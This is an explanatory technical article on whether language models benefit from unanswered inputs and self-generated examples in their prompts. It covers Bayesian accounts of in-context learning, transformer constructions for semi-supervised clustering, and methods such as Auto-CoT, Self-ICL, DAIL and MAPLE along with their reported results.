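Every answer after the first has other answers before it, and a reasoning model may have worked through several questions in its thinking before it writes the first one.

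The gain also varied by model and dataset. On SciTab, one of the question-answering sets, DeepSeek-R1 went from 71% to 97%, while o1 went from 70% to 71%. SciTab alone accounts for more than a third of DeepSeek-R1's average improvement. On GSM8K, where both models were already near the top of the scale, they scored one or two points lower in batches of 15.

In *Semantic Homogeneity As Demonstration*, Chen, Pan and Tsang (2026) turned each test input into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and grouped similar inputs into batches. A language model then labeled the whole group, with no example pairs in the prompt. In a variant, each input came with a hint, a label predicted by a separate model. They tested both versions on eight datasets with two language models.

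Grouping alone could beat grouping with hints when a group mixed inputs with different labels. Suppose a bank sorts customer messages, and the program groups lost cards with declined cards because all the messages mention a card. If most of the group is about lost cards, a message about a declined card may get the hint "lost card", and the language model may follow it. Without the hint, the model would use only the message, which is clear. In uniform groups the hints were more reliable but added less, because the similarity of the inputs had already made the labels easier to tell apart.

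However, Chen and colleagues use a small labeled set to form the groups, so group membership already carries some information about the answer. If the program has learned from labeled messages which ones belong together, the messages in a group are likely to share a label. The same messages in a random batch would not carry that information, so this result is weaker evidence for the value of unlabeled inputs than it seems from the empty answer slots.

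### Training on the inputs instead

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, exposed models to unanswered inputs through their weights. This isn't in-context learning, but it tests whether the inputs contain anything useful when there is no list to continue. Before answering a set of test questions, the model trains on the questions themselves by lowering their perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts a text:

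perplexity(x) = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_t₋₁))

T is the number of tokens in the question, and the sum runs over all of them. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The method skips questions below about 20 and gives more weight to those further above it, because the researchers found that easily predicted questions contributed less and could even hurt. It trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, which helps the model keep its general knowledge.

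Better prediction of the questions could improve the answers because the same weights produce both. For a small training step of size η, the log probability of the correct answer y changes by roughly

η × ⟨∇ log p(x), ∇ log p(y | x)⟩

Each ∇ is a gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. The angle brackets combine the two gradients into one number, which is positive if they point in broadly the same direction. Hu and colleagues calculated this number in Llama-3.1-8B for 400 batches of questions and answers, and it was zero or higher in 98.75% of them. So a step that makes a question more likely usually makes its correct answer more likely too. The calculation doesn't rule out that the same step also makes a wrong answer with the same vocabulary more likely.

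The method improved answers to ordinary instructions. For Llama3-8B-Instruct, the score rose from 0.375 to 0.427 on the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset and from 0.367 to 0.379 on Dolly. These scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a change of style could account for part of the increase. On GSM8K, where an answer is right or wrong, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 91.0% for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct and from 76.1% to 80.7% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Two other models gained only about half a percentage point.

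Training on all the questions before answering any of them may have helped. In a version that instead updated the weights once every 100 questions while the model was answering, Llama3-8B-Instruct's score on medical questions rose from 0.127 to 0.134, compared with 0.237 in the main version. However, the version with updates during answering trained on only about a third as many questions, and it did better than the main version on agriculture.

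The training objective mattered a great deal. Tent, an older method that trains a model to be more confident in its predictions on unlabeled inputs, lowered the Alpaca-GPT4 score from 0.375 to 0.200. In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had more success with a related method, training models to give answers with consistent meanings to unlabeled questions. The base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 30.7% to 48.1% on mathematics benchmarks. Because that training uses the model's own answers, the gain is weak evidence about the effect of the questions alone. Format may also explain part of it, since Liu, Chen and colleagues had found that this model's mathematics scores depend heavily on the template.

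Hu and colleagues' result doesn't fit neatly with the idea that unsolved problems cue familiar skills, because the most useful questions for training were the ones the model predicted worst. Training on questions may work differently from seeing them in a prompt. After training, the model gets each question by itself, so nothing in the prompt suggests that another question should come next. This could be why inputs without answers helped here and failed in so many prompts. But all the models Hu and colleagues trained were instruction-tuned or chat models, which had already been trained to answer questions. A base model trained only on questions might mostly get better at writing questions.

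## How can inputs without answers carry information about the answers?

An unanswered input can make an answer easier to predict if it helps identify the task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) builds a theory of in-context learning on this idea. It assumes that every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what kind of text tends to follow what. A model that predicts documents well therefore has to infer the concept from the text so far. In the paper's example, the prompt gives Albert Einstein's nationality as German and Mahatma Gandhi's as Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". In biographies a nationality often follows a name, so "Polish" becomes the likely next word.

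Let θ stand for the concept, which for present purposes is the task. The probability of an answer y to a new input x is an average over all the tasks the model might be facing:

p(y | x, prompt) = Σ_θ p(y | x, θ) × p(θ | x, prompt)

The prompt acts through the last factor, the probability of each task given the text. If the prompt contains n inputs and no answers, Bayes' theorem gives this probability as

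p(θ | x₁, …, x_n) ∝ p(θ) × p(x₁ | θ) × … × p(x_n | θ)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The prior p(θ) reflects how common the task was in training, and each remaining factor is the likelihood of one input under that task. No answer appears on the right-hand side. Multiplying the likelihoods treats the inputs as independent once the task is fixed. Xie and colleagues justify this as an approximation when a separator, such as a line break, comes between examples.

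Suppose a prompt lists English words, and the task is to give either the plural of a noun or the past tense of a verb. The last word is "watch", which is equally common in both kinds of exercise and could become "watches" or "watched". The words before it are "laugh", "jump" and "cook". Each can be a noun, but suppose each is three times as likely to appear in a past-tense exercise. If the two tasks are equally common to begin with, these three words raise the odds in favor of the past tense from 1:1 to 27:1 (3 × 3 × 3). The probability of "watched" therefore rises from 50% to 96%, even though the prompt contains no answers. If plural exercises were nine times as common to begin with, the odds would be 27:9, a probability of 75%.

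Now suppose the choice is between the past tense and the "-ing" form. Both exercises list verbs, so every word is equally likely in either, and each factor leaves the odds unchanged. However many verbs are listed, "watched" and "watching" still have a probability of 50% each. One answered example, "jump → jumped", would show that the exercise is about the past tense. Reviews without labels likewise can't distinguish a sentiment task with normal labels from one with swapped labels, because the reviews are the same in both.

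Between these extremes, the odds in favor of the true task θ* over a rival θ grow roughly as exp(n × D). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(x | θ*) and p(x | θ), which measures how much the typical inputs of the two tasks differ and is zero when they don't. The calculation also assumes that an answer comes next, but a list without answers is itself evidence for a kind of document that has none.

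Xie and colleagues prove their results for complete examples, but the inputs in those examples also provide evidence about the concept. Longer examples lower the error even when the prompt can't fully rule out some rival concepts, because every extra token adds evidence. They tested this by training small networks on about 10 million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training, so the theory describes task recognition. Since every example in these tests ended with an output, the tests don't show how much the inputs alone would contribute.

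Researchers disagree about whether large language models work this way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian account to large models, while *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work on both sides, including an argument that their in-context learning is not Bayesian. But the word-list example only requires a model to shift toward tasks whose typical inputs it has just seen, which it could do without exact Bayesian inference.

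### When inputs and rule are linked

The limit in the second example is older than language models and comes from semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labeled examples with many unlabeled ones. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Improved Generalization* (Mey and Loog, 2019) describes a result by Seeger from 2000. He considered data in which one parameter determines the inputs and another determines the rule from inputs to labels. If the two parameters are chosen independently, unlabeled inputs don't change what a Bayesian learner believes about the rule, however many there are.

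Whether inputs carry information about the answers can depend on which causes the other, an idea that *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) developed. The distribution of inputs may contain information about the rule linking inputs to labels if the label causes the input, but it should not if the input causes the label, as *Semi-Supervised Learning, Causality and the Conditional Cluster Assumption* (2019) explains. For example, an illness causes its symptoms, so patients' symptoms may fall into groups that match illnesses, even if nobody has recorded a diagnosis. The causes of an illness need not form such groups.

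By this reasoning, film reviews in a prompt should carry more information about their labels than instructions carry about their responses. A reviewer has an opinion first and then picks the words, so the label comes before the input. An instruction comes before its response, so a list of instructions should carry little information about how to respond beyond what the model already associates with instructions of that kind. Applying the reasoning to prompts is an inference, and real text is messier than either causal model.

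### Two clusters and a missing sign

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning*, studied a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Each input is a point, a list of d numbers, and belongs to one of two clusters:

x_i = y_i × μ + noise

The true label y_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The vector μ has length 1 and a new random direction for each prompt, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. One cluster is therefore centered on μ and the other on −μ. Each true label appears in the prompt with probability p, and a 0 replaces it otherwise. The model has to label a new point.

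The points (1, 0.5), (1, −0.5), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5) fall two on the right and two on the left, so the clusters appear to lie along the horizontal axis. But μ could be (1, 0), which makes the right-hand cluster positive, or (−1, 0), which makes it negative. The clusters are in the same two places either way, so the four points are equally likely under either value. More points would locate the axis more precisely but would not show which cluster is positive.

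Statisticians call this label switching, and it gets worse with more classes. Two clusters can be named in two ways, three in six, and ten in more than 3.6 million. *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) uses unlabeled data to find the clusters and labeled data to match them to classes.

Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can do the first part with no labels in the prompt. Chen, Wu and Fang (2025), in *Transformers as Unsupervised Learning Algorithms*, trained one to estimate the centers and sizes of two to five clusters from unlabeled points, and it did better than a standard clustering algorithm. He, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers versus the EM Algorithm in Multi-class Clustering*, had a transformer sort points into clusters and scored it under whichever assignment of names fitted best, so an output with the right clusters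 but every name swapped would have counted as perfect. That scoring is fair for clustering, but a user who wants to know which reviews are positive also needs the right names.

### Why one layer ignores the unlabeled points

Suppose only the first of the four points, (1, 0.5), is labeled, and its label is +1. A learner that uses only labeled data would estimate μ as (1, 0.5), which is tilted away from the horizontal axis. It classifies a new point by the sign of the point's dot product with this estimate. For (0.4, −1), the dot product is 0.4 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = −0.1, so the learner assigns the label −1, even though the point is on the right, nearer to the positive cluster.

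The unlabeled points can correct the tilt in two steps:

1. Give every point a provisional label by multiplying it by the current estimate. The four points get 1.25, 0.75, −0.75 and −1.25.
2. Multiply each point by its provisional label and add up the results. The new estimate is (4, 0.5), which is almost horizontal.

The new point now scores 0.4 × 4 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.1, which gives the correct label. One more round would produce (16, 0.5).

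Li and colleagues prove that a single layer of linear attention can't use unlabeled points to learn about the labels. A transformer uses attention to combine information from different positions in its prompt, and the linear version leaves out a normalizing step, which makes it easier to analyze. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the points in the prompt, and y the column of their labels, with zeros for missing labels. One layer can use the sum Xᵀy, but unlabeled points add nothing to it because their labels are set to zero. It can also use XᵀX, which describes how the points are spread out, but only in combination with weights fixed during training.

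Those fixed weights do not help find the positive side. Every task in training has a mirror image with the same points and the opposite labels, so a term that ignores the labels points the wrong way as often as the right way. Li and colleagues similarly argue that averaging over all possible directions of μ removes what XᵀX reveals about any one of them. The best single layer therefore reproduces the estimate from labeled data. In their experiments with 10 labeled points, its accuracy stayed the same even with about 10,000 points in the prompt.

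A second layer can multiply XᵀX by Xᵀy, which is the two-step correction above. With more layers, the estimate takes the form

μ̂ = a₀Xᵀy + a₁(XᵀX)Xᵀy + a₂(XᵀX)²Xᵀy + … + a_K(XᵀX)^K Xᵀy

The first term is the estimate from labeled data alone, up to scale. Each later term pulls it further toward the axis on which the points lie. With L layers, the highest power, K, can reach (3^L − 3)/2, which is 3 for two layers and 120 for five. The model can't choose all the coefficients freely, however. Running one layer repeatedly, which Li and colleagues call looping, can also produce powers of XᵀX. In their experiments, most of the improvement came with the second layer.

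Every term contains Xᵀy. If the prompt has no labels, y is all zeros and so is the whole estimate, however many layers the model has. Li and colleagues also derive the error for the case in which infinitely many unlabeled points have revealed the axis. With m labeled points it is

error = Q(1/σ) + Q(√m/σ) − 2 × Q(1/σ) × Q(√m/σ)

Q(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds z. The first term is the chance that noise puts the new point on the wrong side, and the second is the chance that the direction inferred from the labels is wrong. The last term accounts for cases where both mistakes happen and cancel out. The table gives the formula's values for σ = 1.

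| Labeled points | Chance of the wrong direction | Error on a new point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 26.7% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 16.0% |

No method can get the error below 15.9% at this noise level. When the axis is known, a few labels bring the error close to that limit, but without any labels, even knowing the axis perfectly does not reduce the error.

Li and colleagues also tried looping on real data with TabPFN-v2, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables. They gave it 10 labeled and 10 unlabeled rows from each of 17 datasets and repeatedly fed its predictions for the unlabeled rows back in as provisional labels. Average accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.2% after five rounds, though accuracy fell on two datasets. Because the later prompts contained these provisional labels, the gain isn't evidence about inputs without labels.

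### Expectation-maximization in a transformer

The two-step correction is a rough version of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard method for fitting clusters. EM alternates between estimating which cluster each point belongs to and moving the cluster centers to fit those estimates. Liu and Yang show that a four-layer transformer can imitate EM for any number of classes. The transformer appends its current estimates of the centers to the prompt and uses them in the next round, much as a chatbot writes out intermediate reasoning.

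1. In the first round, the fourth layer averages the labeled points of each class. These averages are the starting centers.
2. The first layer computes how likely each unlabeled point is to belong to each class. The probability is higher the closer the point is to that class's center. With centers at 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, a point at 0.5 gets 73% for the first class and 27% for the second.
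3. The second and third layers move every center a small step toward the unlabeled points, and points that probably belong to the class pull harder. The point at 0.5 pulls the first center with a weight of 0.73 and the second with 0.27.
4. The model adds the new centers to the prompt and goes back to step 2. After the last round, each unlabeled point gets the class of the nearest center.

Standard EM moves the centers all the way to their best positions in each round, whereas this version moves them only a small step.

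Liu and Yang prove that with N labeled and M unlabeled points, the squared error of the estimated centers is at most proportional to 1/(N + M^(1/4)). Because of the fourth root, 10,000 unlabeled points lower this bound only as much as 10 labeled ones, apart from constants. The true benefit could be larger, since this is only an upper bound on the error. In a test with three classes and five labeled points, adding up to 20 unlabeled points improved both the estimated centers and the predicted labels. The trained model also beat the best possible classifier that uses only the labeled points.

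The proof requires enough labeled points to start the centers near their true positions. Without any labeled points, all the centers in this construction would start at zero and every point would seem equally likely to belong to each class, so the centers would move together and never separate. Other ways of starting EM can separate the clusters, as ordinary clustering programs do, but they still wouldn't determine which class name belongs to which cluster.

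### Data that do not form round clusters

Both constructions assume that points of the same class gather around a center. *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning* (Fan, Rosu and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. For example, the points might lie along a rolled-up sheet of paper, with labels that depend on position along the sheet. Two points on neighboring turns of the roll are close in a straight line but far apart along the paper. Many unlabeled points together trace the shape of the roll, which a single labeled point can't reveal.

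The transformer first measures how close each pair of points is, counting only near neighbors as strongly connected. From these connections it computes new coordinates, called a Laplacian eigenmap, in which points are close if a chain of near neighbors joins them. The second part of the transformer uses these coordinates to learn from the few labels. The unlabeled points help by changing which points count as similar, so that a label can spread along the sheet but not across the gap between turns.

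The researchers trained this model only on simple geometric shapes, then tested it on sets of 100 generated images that changed gradually from one to the next. Each image's label depended on its position in the sequence. The model reached about 77% accuracy with 15 labeled images and more than 62% with three, usually 10 to 20 points above the other methods. The sequences suit a method that follows chains of neighbors, so the result is weaker evidence about image collections without this structure.

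Fan and colleagues also trained an ordinary two-layer transformer on features of real photographs with 3% of the labels. Its accuracy was poor until it had about 1,200 training tasks, then jumped just as its internal representation began to separate the classes. This suggests that a transformer can learn to use unlabeled points without a hand-built design. It is less clear whether it learns the same method. The researchers describe the two models' representations as highly aligned, but on average only about 30% of a point's nearest neighbors in one were also its nearest neighbors in the other.

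### Could pretraining supply the missing labels?

These models are very different from a language model reading a list of instructions. They have a few layers, take points instead of text, and were trained on thousands of similar problems whose answers the researchers had. Their format has a slot for every label, so missing labels are clearly marked. The model always produces a label for the new point, never another input. Except in the pure clustering studies, the prompts also contain some labels. The results show that transformers can use unlabeled inputs, but not that language models do.

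A pretrained language model has one advantage over all of them: its prior isn't symmetric. Li and colleagues drew μ from every direction with equal probability, so no assignment of labels was more likely than its opposite. In web text, however, reviews with the word "wonderful" appear next to "positive" far more often than next to "negative". If unlabeled reviews helped a model find the relevant axis, it could use what it learned in pretraining to identify which end is positive.

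The error formula gives a rough estimate of how much this could help. Suppose that the prior picks the right direction 95% of the time and that the unlabeled points have revealed the axis. With σ = 1, the error would be 0.159 + 0.05 − 2 × 0.159 × 0.05, or about 19%, which is lower than with one labeled point in the table and slightly higher than with four. This estimate is an inference from the theory. Li and colleagues, Liu and Yang, and Fan and colleagues did not test it in a language model.

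Geiger and Kern (2025) work out a small case of the same mechanism in *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning*. Each output is the input plus an unknown shift, and the learner starts with a prior in which the shift and the average input have a correlation of 0.75. After infinitely many inputs with an average of 1 and no outputs, its best guess for the shift moves from 0 to 0.75. All the information about the shift comes from the prior, and the inputs only determine which part of the prior applies. If the true shift were −1, the same inputs would move the guess in the wrong direction.

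Some evidence suggests that language models have such priors. Base models could usually match descriptions to animals without any examples, and other models only partly followed swapped sentiment labels. But the stronger the prior about labels, the less unlabeled inputs can add. They can help only if the new input leaves the task uncertain, as "watch" did, and the other inputs reduce that uncertainty. A list of animal descriptions adds little when the model can already identify the animal from the last description. Most mathematics problems also state their own task, so this mechanism alone poorly explains the gains reported from prompts that contain only problems.

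## What happens when the model answers the examples itself?

In a later test, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MAPLE*, put unanswered questions into the prompt of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. On date calculations and graduate-level science questions, the improvement was "marginal and unstable" compared with the gain from labeled examples. To address this, they had a model answer the examples first.

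The unanswered examples, version (a) of the prompt, then become self-generated demonstrations, version (e), because the model's own answer follows each one. This restores the pair format without anyone having to write an answer. It isn't obvious why it should help, though, because the answers contain no information from outside the model. Let x be the new question, y its correct answer, x₁ an example question, and ŷ₁ the model's own answer to x₁. The model computes ŷ₁ from x₁, perhaps with some random choices along the way. For an ideal reasoner with the same knowledge as the model, therefore,

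p(y | x, x₁, ŷ₁) = p(y | x, x₁)

Seeing the model's answer ŷ₁ doesn't change the reasoner's prediction of y, because the reasoner could have worked out ŷ₁ alone. If the model also wrote the instruction x₁, using only x, then x₁ doesn't change the prediction either, which remains p(y | x).

Real language models fall short of this ideal because they do a limited amount of computation for each token and have to infer from the text what kind of document they are continuing. A model's own answers might show that an answer should follow each question, set a style for the response, supply reasoning that the model can reuse, or let the model do some of the computation in advance.

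### Writing the examples from scratch

The earliest of these methods starts from the label. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Generated In-Context Learning*, call it SG-ICL. To classify a film review, it works as follows:

1. The program shows the model the new review, names a label such as "negative", and asks for another review with that label.
2. It repeats this with the other labels until it has eight examples.
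3. It puts the examples in front of the new review, and the model picks a label.

Kim and colleagues tested GPT-J, a base model, on two sets of film reviews and two sets of sentence pairs, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other. SG-ICL beat a prompt with no examples on all four. On the film reviews, eight self-made examples beat as many as five gold ones, so they estimate that a self-made example is worth about 0.6 of a gold one (5/8).

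That ratio is an average over eight examples on two sentiment datasets, and there is no evidence that it holds for larger numbers, such as 80 self-made examples matching 50 gold ones. The comparison also somewhat favors the self-made examples, because the model saw the new review when it wrote them, while the gold ones came at random from the training data. When the model saw only the label, its examples were much less similar to the new review (a cosine similarity of 0.07 instead of 0.31, where 1 is the maximum) and helped less. SG-ICL also gets the list of permitted labels from a person, and that list alone accounts for much of what labels contribute in classification.

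In *SELF-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), the model writes its own example questions, so it doesn't need a list of them. It reads the task description and the test question, then writes three more questions, which the prompt asks to be "new", "diverse" and "creative". It answers each of these separately, with no examples. Finally, it answers the test question with the three question-answer pairs in the prompt.

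The researchers tested this on 23 multiple-choice tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection on which earlier models scored below the average human. For text-davinci-003, an instruction-tuned OpenAI model, average accuracy rose from 50.8% without examples to 53.9% with self-made ones. Accuracy improved on 18 tasks and fell on five. Three real examples raised the average to 55.5%, so the self-made examples gave about two thirds of the improvement that real ones did.

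Chen, Wu and colleagues describe Self-ICL as matching real examples, but the version that matched them, at 55.5%, had the model reason step by step before answering. The real examples included no reasoning, and step-by-step reasoning without any examples already scored 53.2%. The fairer figure to compare is therefore the 53.9% that Self-ICL scored without step-by-step reasoning.

Results on individual tasks differ widely from the average. On a task about following directions, self-made examples raised accuracy from 49.2% to 68.0%, while real ones raised it only to 52.8%. On a task about when a person could have been somewhere, self-made examples lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 35.6%. Real examples also lowered it, to 39.2%, which suggests that bad self-written answers were not the main cause.

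### Answering real questions

Auto-CoT takes its questions from the test set and has the model write only the solutions. These are chains of thought, meaning intermediate steps followed by an answer. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Turn every question into a vector, and sort the vectors into clusters, usually eight.
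2. In each cluster, start with the question nearest the center and prompt the model with "Let's think step by step".
3. Keep the solution if the question has at most 60 tokens and the solution at most five steps. Otherwise, try the next question.
4. Put one solved question from each cluster in front of every test question.

The length limits are a simple way to avoid errors, because solutions are more often wrong when they or their questions are long. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the limits cut the average number of wrong solutions from 1.3 to 0.3 out of eight. With its own solutions as examples, text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, scored 92.0% on MultiArith, compared with 91.7% with hand-written solutions and 78.7% with the step-by-step phrase alone.

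Auto-CoT needs the questions in advance, but a variant handles questions that arrive in batches of 30. It answers the first batch without examples and uses those answers as examples for the next. From the second batch on, it did about as well as prompting with hand-written examples.

Su, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstration Augmentation for Zero-shot In-context Learning*, built a whole method, DAIL, on this kind of reuse. After every question, the program stores the question and the model's answer in a memory of up to 2,000 pairs. When the memory is full, it deletes half of them. For each new question, it scores the stored pairs by

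score = similarity to the new question − α × entropy of the old answer

Both quantities are normalized first, and α was 0.1 in the main tests. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the possible answers, so it is low when the model puts most of its probability on one answer. The score therefore favors similar questions that the model answered confidently. A last step picks a varied set from the ten best candidates.

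The table compares the methods. For Auto-CoT, the figures are averages over ten reasoning datasets, and the prompt without examples included the step-by-step phrase.

| Method | Test | Model | No examples | Self-answered examples | Human-answered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-CoT | Ten reasoning datasets | text-davinci-002 | 63.8% | 71.7% | 70.6% |
| Self-ICL | BIG-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 64.1% | 70.8% | 72.5% |
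| DAIL | BIG-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 64.1% | 73.5% | 72.5% |
| Self-ICL | MMLU | Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 58.6% | 61.9% |
| DAIL | MMLU | Mistral-7B | 58.8% | 62.8% | 61.9% |

Auto-CoT and DAIL both did slightly better than human-answered examples, but this may be because their examples were better matched to the questions, not because the model's answers were better. DAIL chose examples for each question, while the human-answered examples were the same for a whole subject. The hand-written solutions in the Auto-CoT study were also less tailored, since five of the six arithmetic datasets shared one set.

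Self-ICL and DAIL both rely on the model's own answers, but only Self-ICL also invents the questions. Su and colleagues tested both methods on MMLU with three models of about 7 billion parameters each. Self-ICL did slightly worse than a prompt without examples on all three. Chen, Wu and colleagues had warned that Self-ICL needs a model that follows instructions well, but one of the three, OpenChat, was a chat model, so tuning alone was not enough to make the method help. DAIL improved all three models. Some of its advantage may come from choosing examples that resemble the current question and that the model answered confidently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using real questions.

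MAPLE, the method that Chen, Wang and colleagues proposed after their disappointing result with unanswered questions, adds self-answered examples to 20 gold ones. Its main concern is which questions to answer. The program links every question, labeled or not, to the 20 most similar ones. It then gives each unlabeled question the score

log P − L × log d

L is the average number of links on the shortest route to a labeled question, P is the geometric average of the number of such routes, and d is the average number of links per question. A high score means the question has many short routes to the labeled ones. The model answers between 20 and 100 of the top-scoring questions. For each test question, the program keeps the three quarters of all examples most closely connected to it.

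With Gemini 1.5 Flash, MAPLE averaged 55.8% on the date calculations and 78.5% on sorting bank customers' messages. When the program chose the questions at random, the averages were about two points lower, at 53.8% and 76.3%. Accuracy generally rose when gold examples replaced self-answered ones and the total stayed at 120.

### What the answers contribute

Chen, Wu and colleagues tested whether the content of the answers matters by replacing Self-ICL's answers with random ones. Average accuracy was lower than with the full method or a single self-answered example, but higher than with an empty prompt. Some of the gain therefore came from the questions, the format or the list of options, and some required answers that the model had worked out. This fits the finding that random labels preserve part of the benefit of real demonstrations.

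Format may have mattered most where the model had trouble giving a valid answer. On Web of Lies, a yes-or-no task about who is telling the truth, the OpenAI model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct scored 15.2% without examples. Guessing would score about 50%, so many of its outputs were probably neither "yes" nor "no" in the required form. Self-ICL raised the score to 38.4%, and DAIL raised it to 52.0%, about the same as guessing in the right format.

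In *Auto-Demo Prompting*, Feng, Hong and Zhang (2024) come close to isolating the effect of the pair format. In ordinary batch prompting, all the answers come after all the questions. They told the model to copy out each question before answering it. In both versions, the model can see all the questions and its own earlier answers, but only copying puts each question next to its answer. Copying improved accuracy in most of their tests with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, GPT-4o scored 95.7% with copying in batches of 16, and 95.3% when it got one problem at a time.

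Feng and colleagues conclude that the earlier pairs act as demonstrations. But copying also puts the current question right before its answer, which could help in a long prompt even if the earlier pairs did nothing. The first question in each batch has no pairs before it, so scoring first questions separately would show how much copying helps by itself.

For longer answers, response style seems to matter a great deal. Chung and colleagues had the model under test generate ten solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. They then compared prompts made of the model's wrong solutions with prompts made of the dataset's correct solutions. The table shows accuracy on geometry problems.

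| Model | Examples | Correct solutions from the dataset | Model's own wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 | 23.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90 | 32.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16 | 58.4% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90 | 57.4% | 59.5% |

Wrong solutions did better in every case. Chung and colleagues argue that this is because a model can more easily follow reasoning written the way it would write it. A wrong solution may also contain many correct steps, and its final answer wouldn't help with a different problem even if it were correct. But the comparison is with the dataset's solutions, which often hurt models without a reasoning mode, so Llama's 12-point advantage could partly come from avoiding that harm.

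They also conclude that self-written examples help weaker models most, because stronger models can learn from anyone's solutions. The evidence for this is mixed. On geometry, Llama did gain more than the stronger Qwen2.5-14B. But on number theory, self-written solutions raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 3.0 to 4.5 points over the dataset's solutions, and the weaker Qwen3-8B's by only 0.2 to 3.0. Qwen3-8B also did better with 16 or 32 solutions by Qwen3-14B than with its own. With 64 and 128, its own were better, by up to seven points (88.5% against 81.2%).

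Zhang and colleagues looked at how the parts of a worked example fit together. They shuffled one part at a time among hand-written examples for MultiArith:

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct examples | 91.7% |
| Questions shuffled | 73.8% |
| Reasoning shuffled | 43.8% |
| Final answers shuffled | 17.0% |

Shuffling the questions did the least harm, since each example's reasoning still led to its answer. The researchers take this as a reason to trust solutions the model writes itself, which are often logical even when the final answer is wrong. An example's question therefore matters less than whether the response makes sense by itself. It still matters, because the model scored 73.8% with shuffled questions, compared with 78.7% with the step-by-step phrase and no examples.

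Reasoning steps also add computation, and it is hard to separate that effect from the effect of the solved examples. Correct examples without reasoning gave only 33.8% accuracy on MultiArith, so most of the benefit of worked examples comes from getting the model to reason about the new question. The step-by-step phrase also gets the model to reason, but Auto-CoT scored 13 points higher, which suggests that the solved examples improved the reasoning too.

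Computation spent on the examples can't be the whole explanation. Self-ICL wrote new examples for every question, while DAIL reused answers that the model had to produce anyway. Self-ICL therefore took 47 to 135 times as long as DAIL on MMLU, but it did worse.

Examples and computation may partly replace each other. With 128 worked geometry examples from the dataset, Qwen3-14B scored 73.1% when it could think before answering and 65.8% when it couldn't. Going from 16 to 128 examples raised its accuracy and shortened its thinking by 24%. Chung and colleagues interpret this as the model taking the procedure from the examples instead of working it out each time. Nobody has shown the same for self-written examples, but they would have to work this way to save computation.

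### How mistakes get copied

Similar examples are usually the most useful, so Zhang and colleagues first tried giving the model the eight questions most similar to each test question, along with its own solutions to them. The model scored 82.8% on MultiArith this way, compared with 86.2% when the eight questions were random. On two other datasets, similar questions did better than random ones when people had written the solutions, so the problem was with the model's solutions.

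One of their cases shows how this happens. The model has to calculate how long a chef needs to cook the rest of 15 potatoes when eight are already cooked and each takes nine minutes. The retrieved examples are the same problem with different numbers, and in each the model had calculated the time for all the potatoes instead of just the remaining ones. With those examples in the prompt, it made the same mistake and answered 135 minutes. With random examples, including one with an arithmetic error, it correctly answered 63.

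Without examples, the model failed on 128 of the 600 MultiArith questions (21.3%). It still failed on 46.9% of these with similar examples, but on only 25.8% with random ones. In one cluster of similar questions, the error rate without examples was 52.3%, so a question from that cluster would tend to get several examples with the same mistake. This is why Auto-CoT takes one question from each cluster. Its accuracy didn't fall significantly even when half of its examples were wrong, presumably because they were wrong in different ways.

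Classification has a simpler version of this problem, called the copying effect, in which a model gives the new input the label of the most similar example. Self-ICL risks this effect because the model bases its example questions on the one it has to answer. When Chen, Wu and colleagues removed the request for diversity, the invented questions became more similar to the original and accuracy fell. But asking for diversity doesn't always work. Su and colleagues show three questions that a model invented for a question about the dimensions of a vector product. They differ in little more than the letter used for the vector, some list the same option twice, and the labels are wrong. The model chose the right option without these examples but a wrong one with them.

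The largest drop in these studies is on Causal Judgement, another yes-or-no task, where Self-ICL took gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct from 42.3% to 12.3%. Su and colleagues attribute the drop to poor examples. A score so far below chance again suggests invalid outputs, and Chen, Wu and colleagues noticed that this model tended to ignore formatting instructions. If its self-written answers were in the wrong format, it would have picked up that format from the examples.

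More examples can lower accuracy if many of the answers are wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash gets only about a third of the graduate-level science questions right, so most of its answers to them are probably wrong. As the number of randomly chosen self-answered examples rose from 20 to 100, its accuracy on new questions fell from 36.2% to 33.1%. With examples selected by MAPLE, accuracy stayed at about 37%. On two other tasks, accuracy fell even with MAPLE's selection, which Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute to noise in the labels.

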